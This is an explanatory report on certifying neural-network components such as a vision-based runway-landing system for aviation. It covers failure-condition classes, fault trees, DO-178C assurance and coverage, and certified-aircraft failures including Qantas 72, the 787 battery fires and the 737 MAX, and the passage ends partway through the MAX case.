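# Can AI be safely deployed in aviation and other life-critical settings without full understanding of how it fails?

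## What the question asks

A life-critical system is one whose failure can kill or badly injure people. Examples include aircraft flight controls, radiotherapy machines and railway signals. Before such a system enters service, a public authority usually has to certify it. The maker submits evidence, and the authority decides whether the system meets requirements written in advance. In civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe.

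Certification is a judgement that a system's risk of failure is small enough for its purpose. Some risk always remains, even after engineers have accounted for every protection. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which sets out how the agency plans to treat AI in aircraft, describes safety assurance as the work that gives "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable". Society expects the most safety from scheduled passenger flights and accepts more risk in experimental aircraft and small drones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) report that the target for large airliners is no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, and that actual fatal accident rates come within a factor of ten to a hundred of it.

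With ordinary software, much of the evidence for that judgement comes from how people build it. Programmers write the logic. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes how engineers then connect each behaviour to a documented requirement and check what happens when equipment breaks or sensor data degrades. The FAA notes that conventional techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. A neural network has no such designer, because people choose its general form and training data, and a numerical procedure sets the rest. Whether anyone should fly with such a component depends on what "understanding how it fails" means, and a concrete case helps to distinguish the possible meanings.

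### A network that finds the runway

Student pilots learn to land by looking out of the window. They use the runway's apparent size and shape to judge how far away it is and whether they are on the right path down, according to *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, from Airbus's innovation unit Acubed. Some airliners can already land with no pilot input, but only at runways with the right equipment. A vision-based landing system is meant to get the same guidance from a camera, without equipment on the ground.

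The Swiss company Daedalean built a neural network system to guide small private aeroplanes in landing. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) document it in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a report for the FAA. The report cites figures that give a good reason to want such a system: 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing. EASA uses the same system as a worked case in its guidance on machine learning.

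A forward-looking camera takes six pictures a second. One neural network finds any runways in the picture and draws a box around each. Software then cuts out a 128-by-128-pixel image centred on the chosen runway and passes it to a second network. This network outputs six numbers that describe the runway's outline in the image: the two coordinates of the point where its long edges would meet if extended, three angles, and the distance in pixels to the near end. Each number comes with an uncertainty estimate. Conventional geometry code turns the six numbers into the aircraft's position, and a filter smooths the result.

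In another design, described in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the network outputs the positions of the four runway corners, again with uncertainties. Balduzzi and colleagues decided against relying on corners alone because trees can hide them. Below, "the runway-finding network" means the learned part of any of these designs, which takes a camera image and outputs the runway's location in that image.

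The pilot sees a screen that highlights the runways in view. The pilot picks one, and an indicator shows how far the aeroplane is above or below the proper descent path and how far to the left or right. The pilot steers to correct the deviation and decides whether to land or break off the approach. The guidance runs from about two nautical miles to 0.3 nautical miles (roughly 550 metres) before the runway, in daylight and reasonable visibility. Balduzzi and colleagues also consider a second use, in which the same numbers go straight to an autopilot on an aircraft with no human in the loop.

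Small errors in the image become large errors in the air. For a camera pointed at a distant runway, to a good approximation,

distance = f × w / p

where w is the runway's real width, p is its apparent width in pixels and f is a constant of the camera. Take some invented numbers: a runway 3,000 metres away appears ten pixels wide, and the network's output makes it twelve. The computed distance is then 2,500 metres, which is wrong by half a kilometre. Valentin and colleagues give a similar scale for real approaches, where an error of more than two pixels can put the position out by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of approach.

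### How training works

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters. Runway-finding networks usually have millions of them. Before training, the parameters are largely random and the output is useless. Supervised learning, the kind of training that matters here, adjusts the parameters until the outputs match examples for which people already know the right answer.

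Each example is a pair: an image x and the correct outline y. A formula m measures how far the network's output f(x) is from y. Over n training examples the average error is

E_in = (1/n) × [m(f(x₁), y₁) + … + m(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

The training program calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower this error, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with more images many thousands of times.

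A low E_in does not show that a network will perform well in service, because a large network can memorise its training examples. The relevant measure is E_out, the average error over all the images the system will ever meet, weighted by how likely each is to turn up. Nobody can compute E_out, so developers estimate it from images they kept out of training. For example, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of about 110,000 simulated and satellite runway images, puts roughly half of the airports in the training set and the other half in the test set, so that no network can score well by memorising the test runways.

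Training a neural network is more like tuning than design. Balduzzi and colleagues describe, in simplified form, four attempts to train the network that detects runways. In the first, the error on training images fell while the error on other images rose, a sign of memorising. They then used a simpler model and more varied images, but it did poorly on both sets. In the third attempt, changing the size of the parameter adjustments over time closed most of the gap but missed the target. The fourth, with more varied images and smaller adjustments, reached it. Nobody needed to know what the individual parameters do, and they write that nobody can inspect or understand them one by one afterwards.

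Once training ends, the developers normally freeze the network's parameters, so the same image gives the same output every time. Investigators can then replay a recorded image and reproduce a failure on the ground. But repeatability is a limited guarantee, because the camera almost never delivers the same image twice. Even in greyscale, with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible 128-by-128-pixel images has more than 39,000 digits. Almost all of these images are meaningless noise, but those that could come from a real approach are still far too many to test. The developers have no written rule for working out the output for an untested image in advance. They have to run the network to find out, so its behaviour can surprise them even though it is repeatable.

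The FAA calls a model "learned" AI if its parameters are frozen in service, and "learning" AI if they keep changing. A maker may collect flight data and retrain a frozen model, but each new version goes through safety assurance before it flies. A model that adapts in operation has no stable version to assess, because the model in use on Friday differs from the one tested on Monday and may perform worse. The FAA treats the assurance of such systems as a research topic. Daedalean's networks are frozen, which has the modest drawback that they don't improve with repeated landings at a difficult runway. The rest of this report covers frozen models unless it states otherwise.

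### How often, under which conditions, and why

A network can make an error without causing the aircraft to fail. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) examines a related network that keeps a taxiing aeroplane on the runway, and includes a case in which the vision network's estimates were wrong but the rest of the control system apparently coped. Certification has to deal with the effect on the aircraft, such as misleading guidance during landing. A person who claims to understand how the runway-finding network contributes to that effect could be claiming to know how often it goes wrong, under which conditions, or why. People often treat these as the same claim, but someone can know one of these things without knowing the others.

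Frequency is the easiest to learn without the rest, since it takes only a test set and some counting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network places the runway correctly in 99 of 100 test images. That score fits a network that errs at random equally as well as one that errs on every image taken at dusk, if dusk makes up one image in a hundred. The difference is enormous for an owner who flies home from work every evening. The score does not identify a cause either. Valentin and colleagues point out that test results alone do not readily distinguish a network that relies on the runway's geometry from one that relies on some coincidence in the data. More refined statistics have the same gap. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a network whose uncertainty estimates match its actual errors well. Those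 estimates are valuable, but they describe the size of the errors and not their origin.

We can know the conditions under which a system fails without knowing how often it fails or why. Daedalean flew its prototype in Florida in March 2021 with FAA staff on board. During cruise between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as though it were a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues remark that the bridges looked like a runway's two ends, which is a sensible guess at the reason but does not show which calculation inside the network produced the mistake. The flight also did not establish how many other rivers with bridges would have the same effect. On the second flight, in the evening, the FAA pilots reported that the system did not detect a runway that they could see. Part of the cause is clear, since the camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made its pictures darker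 than the view from the cockpit. That explanation leaves open how dark is too dark for the network and how often a pilot would meet that light.

Failures correspond only loosely to conditions that people can name. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, stress that a model may handle some images unlike its training data and fail on others that look ordinary. A list of conditions such as "low sun" and "wet runway" therefore shows where failures are more likely. It may not include every condition that triggers a failure, and the network may work well in some of the conditions listed.

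One failure in the Florida flights was fully explained, but its frequency is unknown. On one approach the system slightly underestimated both its distance from the runway and its height above it, because the onboard database had the wrong runway width. A single camera image cannot be used to distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one far away, so the software uses the width from the database as w in the formula above. If w is five per cent too small, the calculated distance and height are also five per cent too small. Because both shrink in the same proportion, the angle of descent stayed about right. An engineer can predict the error for any wrong entry, but would have to survey the database to find out which runways have wrong entries and how many there are.

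The explanation of that fault is clear largely because the fault lay outside the learned part. Explanations of what happens inside a network are less complete. Valentin and colleagues trained their own runway-finding network and found that its final step relies mostly on internal signals that track the runway's structure, and little on those that track haze or colour. This partly explains why the network works, but it doesn't tell us how often the network fails. Valentin and colleagues also accept that no one can yet fully explain a modern network's inner workings.

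### Which knowledge, for which use

If safety means acceptable risk, there is an obvious case for judging a system by how often it fails. An unexplained failure is no worse for a passenger than an explained one if both are equally rare. But a failure rate is measured under a particular mix of conditions, and it may not hold in a different season, at a different airport or with a different camera. Operators therefore also need to know the conditions in which the system fails, so that they can avoid them. A list of known conditions, however, includes only those that somebody thought to test or happened to encounter. A causal account of the failures could in principle also cover cases that nobody has tried. It is open to dispute whether anyone can get a good enough account, and whether other protections make one unnecessary. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* already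 allows that engineers may not always be able to open what it calls the "AI black box", and that the remaining risk may need to be handled by other means.

How a network is used matters as much as the network itself. A pilot who follows the display on a clear afternoon can look up, see that the supposed runway is a river, and ignore the guidance. An autopilot that uses the same numbers on an aircraft with nobody on board has no such check unless the designers supply one. An incomplete understanding of how the network fails might therefore be tolerable with the pilot but not with the autopilot, even if the network and its errors are identical.

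Before an authority can reasonably accept the residual risk of a frozen learned model in a particular use, must someone know how often the model fails, under which conditions, why, or some combination of these? How does the answer change with what the model controls and what happens when it is wrong?

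## Failure conditions and how aviation certifies against them

Aircraft certification starts from the possible harms, so it does not need a complete list of the ways an airliner can go wrong, which nobody has ever had. A failure condition, such as misleading guidance during landing, is a harmful effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people to which one or more failures or errors contribute. A triggering condition is an input or circumstance that makes a system misbehave, such as low sun on a wet runway. A single failure condition may have thousands of triggering conditions. The manufacturer has to list the failure conditions and show that each is rare enough given how much harm it would do.

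That list can be short even for a complicated system. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how makers of large aeroplanes can show that their systems are safe, gives the example of equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can force a landing aircraft down. The software may be intricate, but an engineer can list its possible failures without reading the code: false alerts, misleading information and the loss of predictions.

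Engineers still have to consider the phase of flight, bad weather and outside events such as bird strikes, because these can make the same effect harmless or deadly. They use these circumstances mainly to judge how severe an effect would be, and don't try to list every circumstance that could cause it.

The FAA also separates failures from errors. In a failure, a part stops working as intended. An error is a mistake by the crew or a mechanic, or a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. Engineers calculate probabilities for failures but rely on disciplined development to prevent errors. When Daedalean's system tracked a river with two bridges as a runway, no part had broken and the network had correctly computed its output from its parameters, so the fault looks more like a development error.

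### Severity and permitted frequency

Section 25.1309 of the American rules for large aeroplanes, and its European counterpart CS 25.1309, tie the permitted frequency of a failure condition to its severity. The FAA gives these classes and limits:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
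| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or slightly smaller safety margins | May happen during the life of each aeroplane | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Unlikely for any one aeroplane, several times across a fleet | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | A few times in the life of all aeroplanes of the type | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
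| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Not expected in the life of all aeroplanes of the type | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The word "about" has a defined tolerance. For a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, a calculated value up to three times the limit can still pass. For a minor one, the manufacturer does not have to calculate a value.

No single failure may cause a catastrophe either, however improbable, apart from a few cases that any experienced engineer would dismiss as unrealistic. A "single failure" includes any group of failures that the maker cannot show to be independent, so two cameras fogging up together counts as one failure. The FAA also will not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the event can happen.

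For a landing function, the FAA applies the limit to each flight instead of averaging the risk over flight hours. A catastrophic error in landing guidance must therefore have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per landing. If engineers averaged the risk over a ten-hour flight, the function could fail ten times as often per landing and still meet the limit.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. As the FAA recounts, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that all system hazards together should cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check that total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic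 failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The hundred is an assumed round number, and the tenth is a rough estimate. Different starting values give different targets. NASA's *Expected Safety Level For AAM* (2022), a set of slides about air taxis and similar new aircraft, includes the same calculation for small single-engine aeroplanes. These aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours when flying without outside visibility, and systems again caused about a tenth of the accidents. The calculation assumes only ten catastrophic failure conditions because the aircraft are simpler. The resulting target is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times less strict than the airliner target. The targets for the runway-finding network could therefore be very different in a private aeroplane and in an airliner.

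NASA warns that people have mistaken these design targets for overall flight safety targets, and the FAA likewise says they are not goals for the accident rate. The fatal accident rate for airliners can therefore be well above 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would together cause an average of one catastrophe every ten million flight hours, in addition to accidents caused by weather, maintenance and pilots.

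A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so no maker can confirm the target by test flights. Engineers have to calculate the failure rate from the measured failure rates of parts, and they first need to decide which failure conditions to calculate it for.

### A hazard assessment of the runway-finding network

That decision comes from a functional hazard assessment. Early in the design, engineers take each function of the aircraft, ask what would happen if it stopped working, gave wrong results or operated when it should not, and grade each effect. The FAA describes this as a study of operational vulnerabilities rather than a detailed analysis of how the system works inside.

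Here is an assessment for the function "supply the aircraft's position relative to the runway on final approach". The grades are illustrative, and no authority has issued them. The middle column covers a pilot following a display in daylight with the runway in sight. The right-hand column covers an autopilot landing a passenger aircraft with no pilot able to take over.

| Failure condition | Pilot with display | Autopilot alone |
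|---|---|---|
| Loss of guidance, evident at once | Minor: the pilot lands by eye or breaks off the approach | Hazardous: the aircraft must climb away and land by other means. Catastrophic if it has none |
| Misleading guidance without a warning | Major: the pilot must notice the mistake and correct it near the ground | Catastrophic: the aircraft may hit the ground short of the runway or beside it |
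| False warning that the guidance is unreliable | Minor: an unnecessary second approach | Major: an unnecessary climb and second approach, with less fuel left |

The incidents on the Florida test flights all fit into these rows. On an approach, the river with bridges would have caused misleading guidance, as would a large enough error in the runway database. The runway that the system missed in the evening is a loss of guidance. The engineers didn't have to think of rivers or dusk to write these rows. This is the main strength of working from the top down, because an unforeseen triggering condition usually leads to a failure condition already on the list.

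The table does not show how often these failures happen, and its grades depend on assumptions about how pilots will respond. The "major" grade in the middle column depends on pilots looking up, distrusting the display and acting in time. Another team could reasonably choose "hazardous" for a tired pilot in haze. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so specialists instead judge whether the crew would recognise the problem and could deal with it without excessive work. If so, they assume in their analysis that the crew will respond correctly. A hazard classification for the Boeing 737 MAX relied on such an assumption, with fatal results.

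Some triggering conditions return to the analysis at this stage. If an aeroplane is designed to operate in a certain condition, such as landing in very low visibility, engineers should usually assume that the condition is present. By the same reasoning, if the runway-finding network is approved for landings into low sun, its maker cannot discount a dangerous error just because low sun is uncommon. The FAA publishes some probabilities that makers may use without further proof, such as one flight in a hundred for a crosswind above 20 knots, but it lists none for low sun or a wet runway. A maker who wanted credit for the rarity of these conditions would first have to know that they upset the network, and then supply sound statistics.

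### From a failure condition down to its causes

A fault tree is a diagram with one failure condition at the top and its possible causes below. An "or" joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an "and" joins causes that must occur together. Suppose the autopilot has a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the guidance and triggers a climb if something looks wrong. Misleading guidance without a warning then occurs only if the position is wrong *and* the monitor does not react.

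With invented numbers, let a camera fault corrupt the position on 6 in 10 million landings and a computer fault on 4 in 10 million. Either is sufficient, so their probabilities add up to one in a million. Let the monitor be out of order on one landing in a thousand. Then

(6 × 10⁻⁷ + 4 × 10⁻⁷) × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per landing.

Engineers call a dead monitor a latent failure because nobody notices it until they need the monitor. The chance of a latent failure grows with the time between checks. In one FAA example, a part fails four times per million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has failed unnoticed reaches 4 in 1,000. The FAA's usual limit is 1 in 1,000, which would require a check every 250 hours.

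The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If the same low sun dazzles both the camera and a second camera that feeds the monitor, the factor of one in a thousand rises towards one, and the monitor provides almost no protection. Engineers therefore check separately for such common-cause failures.

The network itself is much harder to put in this tree. Manufacturers can count how often cameras and processors wear out or break, but a network does neither. Testing gives its developers the share of images it gets wrong, but the tree needs a probability of failure per landing. At an illustrative speed of 70 knots, Daedalean's system captures about 500 images while it gives guidance. If the network gets one image in a hundred wrong at random, each approach contains about five errors, and the smoothing software may well remove their effect. But if that one percent consists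 of every image taken at dusk, the software has no correct results to work with on a dusk approach.

### Assurance levels

Ordinary software raises a similar problem. It does not wear out, and a mistake in it is present in every copy from the first day. The FAA explains that engineers traditionally found design mistakes by exhaustive testing and direct inspection. This still works for simple equipment, but a complex system has too many possible states to test exhaustively. Its maker may instead use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the consequences of a malfunction could be, the more rigorous this work must be.

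The details are in industry standards. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A covers hazard assessments, fault trees and related methods. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) gives advice on points that engineers may need explained before they can apply the standard.

Under ARP4754B, a function that could cause a catastrophic failure condition normally gets development assurance level A. Level B is for hazardous conditions, C for major, D for minor and E for those with no safety effect. Engineers can sometimes assign lower levels to individual parts if several independent parts would have to go wrong together to cause the failure condition. In the hazard assessment above, the runway-finding function would be level C for the pilot's display and level A for the autopilot.

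For software, developers follow DO-178C, which both the FAA and EASA accept. It sets objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its design. There are 71 at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. The largest increase is from D to C. At level D, developers mostly check the finished software against its main requirements. From level C upwards, they must also examine the detailed design and the code. At levels A and B, more of the checks must be done by someone other than the person who did the work.

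Engineers show that the software's development met the objectives for its level. The level does not imply a failure rate. Level A software has no official failure probability of 10⁻⁹, so engineers may not enter one in the fault tree as they would for a processor.

### Tracing and covering the code

Two of the main checks in DO-178C are traceability and structural coverage. Traceability means that engineers can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so they can find missing functions. They can also trace any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it, and developers have to remove or justify code that no requirement calls for.

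Structural coverage checks the tests. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code ran. Code that did not run points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. Higher software levels require stricter coverage. Suppose the software must display guidance if the pilot has picked a runway and either the network's reported uncertainty is low or the satellite position agrees with the network.

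At level C, the tests must execute every statement. One test in which the guidance appears may be enough for this rule. At level B, the tests must also make the whole decision come out both ways, so two tests suffice. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the result on its own, a criterion with the name "modified condition/decision coverage". Four tests achieve this:

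| Test | Runway picked | Uncertainty low | Satellite agrees | Guidance displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has picked a runway, tests 1 and 3 only in the uncertainty, and tests 3 and 4 only in the satellite position. The two tests in each pair give different results.

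If the programmer typed "and" where the rule has "or", guidance would appear only when all three conditions hold. Two level B tests, one with every answer "yes" and one with every answer "no", would both pass despite the mistake. Test 1 would expose it, because the guidance would fail to appear. Four tests are also fewer than the eight possible combinations, and the gap grows quickly as rules get longer.

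### Discipline in place of a failure rate

Disciplined development thus takes the place of a measured failure rate. The best argument for this substitution is aviation's safety record. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era limits because the safety that aircraft systems achieve in service, with fail-safe design and the accompanying guidance, remains acceptable. According to the NASA slides, American scheduled airlines flew about 192 million hours between 2010 and 2020, with 16 deaths. Defenders can add that the ban on catastrophic single failures should also contain many of the mistakes that developers miss.

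The main objection is that a good process is only indirect evidence of a good product. Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, applies this argument to learned components, adapting a 2007 report on dependable software from the US National Research Council. A factory can test a sample of bolts, infer how good its process is, and from that judge the untested bolts, because the bolts are nearly alike. But two programs from the same team may share only the process. Neogi expects more rigorous development to produce better learned components, but does not accept it as the only evidence that a component is good.

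DO-178C's software levels also have a weakness. The permitted probability of a catastrophic failure condition is a hundred times lower than that of a hazardous one, but nothing in the standard establishes that level A software fails a hundred times less often than level B software. Level A adds only two objectives and stricter independence requirements, which would have to produce that hundredfold difference. Even regulators who accept DO-178C seem wary of relying on the development process in the same way for machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports the FAA's concern that a draft industry standard for learned models emphasizes how developers work and puts too little weight on evaluating the finished model.

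The record is strong evidence that careful development works when combined with backups, trained crews and long experience of similar equipment, but weaker evidence that the development process works by itself. It also comes from software that people wrote line by line, where reviews and coverage checks can find the mistakes that matter. The evidence does not necessarily apply to a component whose important mistakes those checks cannot find.

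### What trained parameters do to DO-178C

On the aircraft, the runway-finding network consists of a fairly small program and a large file of parameters, or weights. DO-178C suits the program well. Developers can trace its code, review it, measure how long it takes to run, and control which version flies. They also have to check that the flight computer reproduces the training computer's results. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that differences between the two computers can introduce subtle discrepancies. Even if a team met all 71 objectives for the program, the network would still mistake the river for a runway, because that error comes from the parameters.

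The first difficulty is writing the requirements. Engineers can require the network to place each runway corner within two pixels and test whether it does. DO-178C also expects them to refine that requirement until a programmer could write code from it. Nobody can specify what a runway looks like in terms of pixels, which is why developers trained a network. The training images serve as that part of the specification. If they contain no rivers with bridges, the specification does not cover, even implicitly, how the network should handle one.

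Bezzecchi and colleagues note that being unable to interpret parameters individually limits how directly a developer can trace a requirement to its implementation. The developer can record which images and training run produced the model. Those records help reconstruct how the model was made, but they do not identify the parameters that make it reject rivers as runways. A reviewer also cannot find and delete an unwanted function, as they could with surplus code, because the parameters that lead the model to mistake a river for a runway probably also help it find real runways.

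Full structural coverage is trivial to achieve for a neural network. In ordinary software, different inputs take different paths through the code, so a path that no test has taken is a warning that the tests are incomplete. A network performs practically the same sequence of calculations for every image. Many networks include a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, but one image sends so many numbers through it that some are replaced and others are not. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. One photograph of a runway at noon would satisfy the measure, even though the developers would still know almost nothing about how the network performs at dusk.

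Choosing tests is also harder. Normally engineers group inputs that the software should treat alike, then test a few from each group and some at the boundaries. If a warning should appear above ten degrees of bank, they try values just below and just above ten. For camera images, nobody knows where the network's boundaries are. Neogi observes that limited testing can support broad conclusions about physical parts because their behaviour is continuous, but cannot give compelling evidence about a learned component for all conditions. It is also unclear what "coverage" means for such a component.

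SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether existing standards are compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. Engineers can still write the hazard assessment, since it doesn't require knowing how the network works. The fault tree still works for the camera, the computer and the monitor, but it also contains a box labelled "network gives wrong runway position". Engineers would support such a box with a measured failure rate for a processor, or with evidence from the development process for hand-written software. The network's test score is not a failure rate per landing, and the usual development evidence mostly concerns the program around the network's parameters.

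How much this matters depends on the software level. At level D, developers mainly test the finished software against its requirements, so a neural network can go through most of the usual steps. Checks of detailed design, code and structural coverage begin at level C and are most demanding at level A. Using a trained network therefore removes little of the evidence needed to certify an advisory display with only minor failure conditions, but it removes the most important evidence for an autopilot that lands passengers. EASA's initial decision to exclude learned components from levels A and B is consistent with this.

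## Certified systems that failed in ways nobody foresaw

Aviation certifies conventional equipment without fully understanding it, though the difficulty of fitting a trained network into DO-178C can suggest otherwise. The Airbus A330, Boeing 787, Boeing 737 MAX and Airbus A320 all passed certification, and each later failed in a way its maker had not predicted. These four cases show what the engineers did not know beforehand, and how much they still did not know when they let the aircraft carry passengers again. Because the cases were chosen for their failures, they cannot show how often certified aircraft fail in ways their makers did not predict.

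### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The dive injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. After a three-year investigation, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau concluded in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the flight control computers had commanded the dive in response to false angle-of-attack data.

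The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the computers push the nose down when the angle becomes dangerous. Three separate units supplied a value for the angle, so that two good ones could expose a bad one. The computers processed the values as follows:

1. They compared the three values.
2. If all three agreed, they used the average of the values from units 1 and 2.
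3. If the value from unit 1 or unit 2 differed greatly from the other two, they used a remembered value for the next 1.2 seconds.

A single brief spike did no harm because it ended before the computers went back to using current readings. But the design could not handle a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the waiting period ended. To use invented numbers, if the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1 reports 50 at that moment, the average of units 1 and 2 is 26 degrees, and the computers push the nose down to prevent a stall that is not happening.

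The ATSB knew of only one case of this coincidence in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the similar A340s. It graded the effect as hazardous, a class with a limit of about one in ten million hours, so the design met its numerical target even with the accident included. The engineers had met that target without knowing the conditions that would cause the failure. In its peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations in the early 1990s, Airbus had not fully considered a unit that produced frequent spikes.

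The spikes probably occurred because the unit's processor attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, but the ATSB could not determine how this happened. It examined a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and found each unlikely. It had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip. The fault had appeared only three times in over 128 million hours of operation, but two of those were in the same unit on the same aircraft. An average failure rate is a poor guide when a few units are far more susceptible than the rest, or when a neural network fails only at dusk.

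A330s kept flying throughout. Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a procedure that told pilots to switch off a unit showing signs of the fault. It revised the procedure in December, and again in January after a second Qantas A330 had the same fault. The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the later, permanent repair, which was new software that dropped the 1.2-second wait and rejected a unit's air data for the rest of the flight if its angle readings were inconsistent. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009. Airbus designed the software to withstand false data from any one unit, whatever the origin, so the repair does not depend on any theory about the spikes.

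### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later a battery of the same model overheated on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. In both incidents a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight lithium-ion cells very probably started a thermal runaway, in which heat drives reactions that release more heat. The runaway then spread to other cells.

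Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent, meaning burst its seal and release gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, counts two such incidents in less than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number in that time is

52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052,

and the probability of two or more is about 0.0052² / 2, or one in 74,000. Bad luck is a poor explanation for a result that unlikely. The prediction was almost certainly wrong.

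The estimated failure rate came from the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and knew of no failures among them. The NTSB found no documented comparison between the loads and surroundings of those cells and the conditions on an aircraft. Boeing also concluded, partly from a single test in 2006, that a short circuit in one cell would not spread. In that test, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. The test battery had no ground wire, unlike the batteries on the aircraft. Japanese investigators later ran nail tests with and without the wire, and the battery went into thermal runaway only with it, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014).

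Boeing was thus wrong about how often cells would vent, did not know the conditions in which the failure would spread, and could not explain why a cell that looked sound would short-circuit. The wrong rate and the misleading nail test both arose because engineers applied a clean result from one setting to another without checking that the two were alike. Developers can easily make the same mistake with a network's results on test images.

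The FAA grounded American 787s on 16 January and cleared them to return about 100 days later with a modified battery. Boeing changed the cells and the charging system to make a failure less likely, and added insulation to make one failing cell less likely to set off others. It also put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. If the battery fails, a disc bursts and the heat and gas escape through the duct.

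Nobody knew at that point why the cells had short-circuited. The NTSB closed its investigation in November 2014 without identifying a precise cause, partly because the fire had destroyed the evidence. The Japanese board suspected cold nights and contamination during manufacture but could not confirm either. In January 2014, after the return to service, another 787 battery overheated at Narita airport. That made three events in less than 250,000 hours, still at least 120 times the predicted rate.

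Accepting containment before finding the root cause was still reasonable. To design the enclosure, engineers needed to know how much heat, pressure and gas a failing battery can produce, but not why it fails. A battery holds a limited amount of energy, and engineers can test the enclosure by forcing a battery to fail on the ground.

But containment only deals with the failure it was built for. An enclosure stops a fire from reaching the cabin, but it cannot replace the electricity that the battery should have supplied. The Japanese board found that a venting cell had very likely caused the battery to disconnect itself unexpectedly, and it wanted the FAA to reassess the risk of losing all electric power. Containment is also hard to reconcile with the FAA's own special condition for the 787, which required a design that ruled out self-sustaining, uncontrolled heating, because an enclosure is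 built on the assumption that such heating may happen. Boeing and FAA representatives had already interpreted the condition narrowly. They told an NTSB hearing that they had considered only failures in which a cell vented with smoke and fire.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward, which changes how the plane handles at high angles of attack. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle became too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

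The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On both flights that crashed, that sensor gave falsely high readings. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots countered it, and MCAS pushed again.

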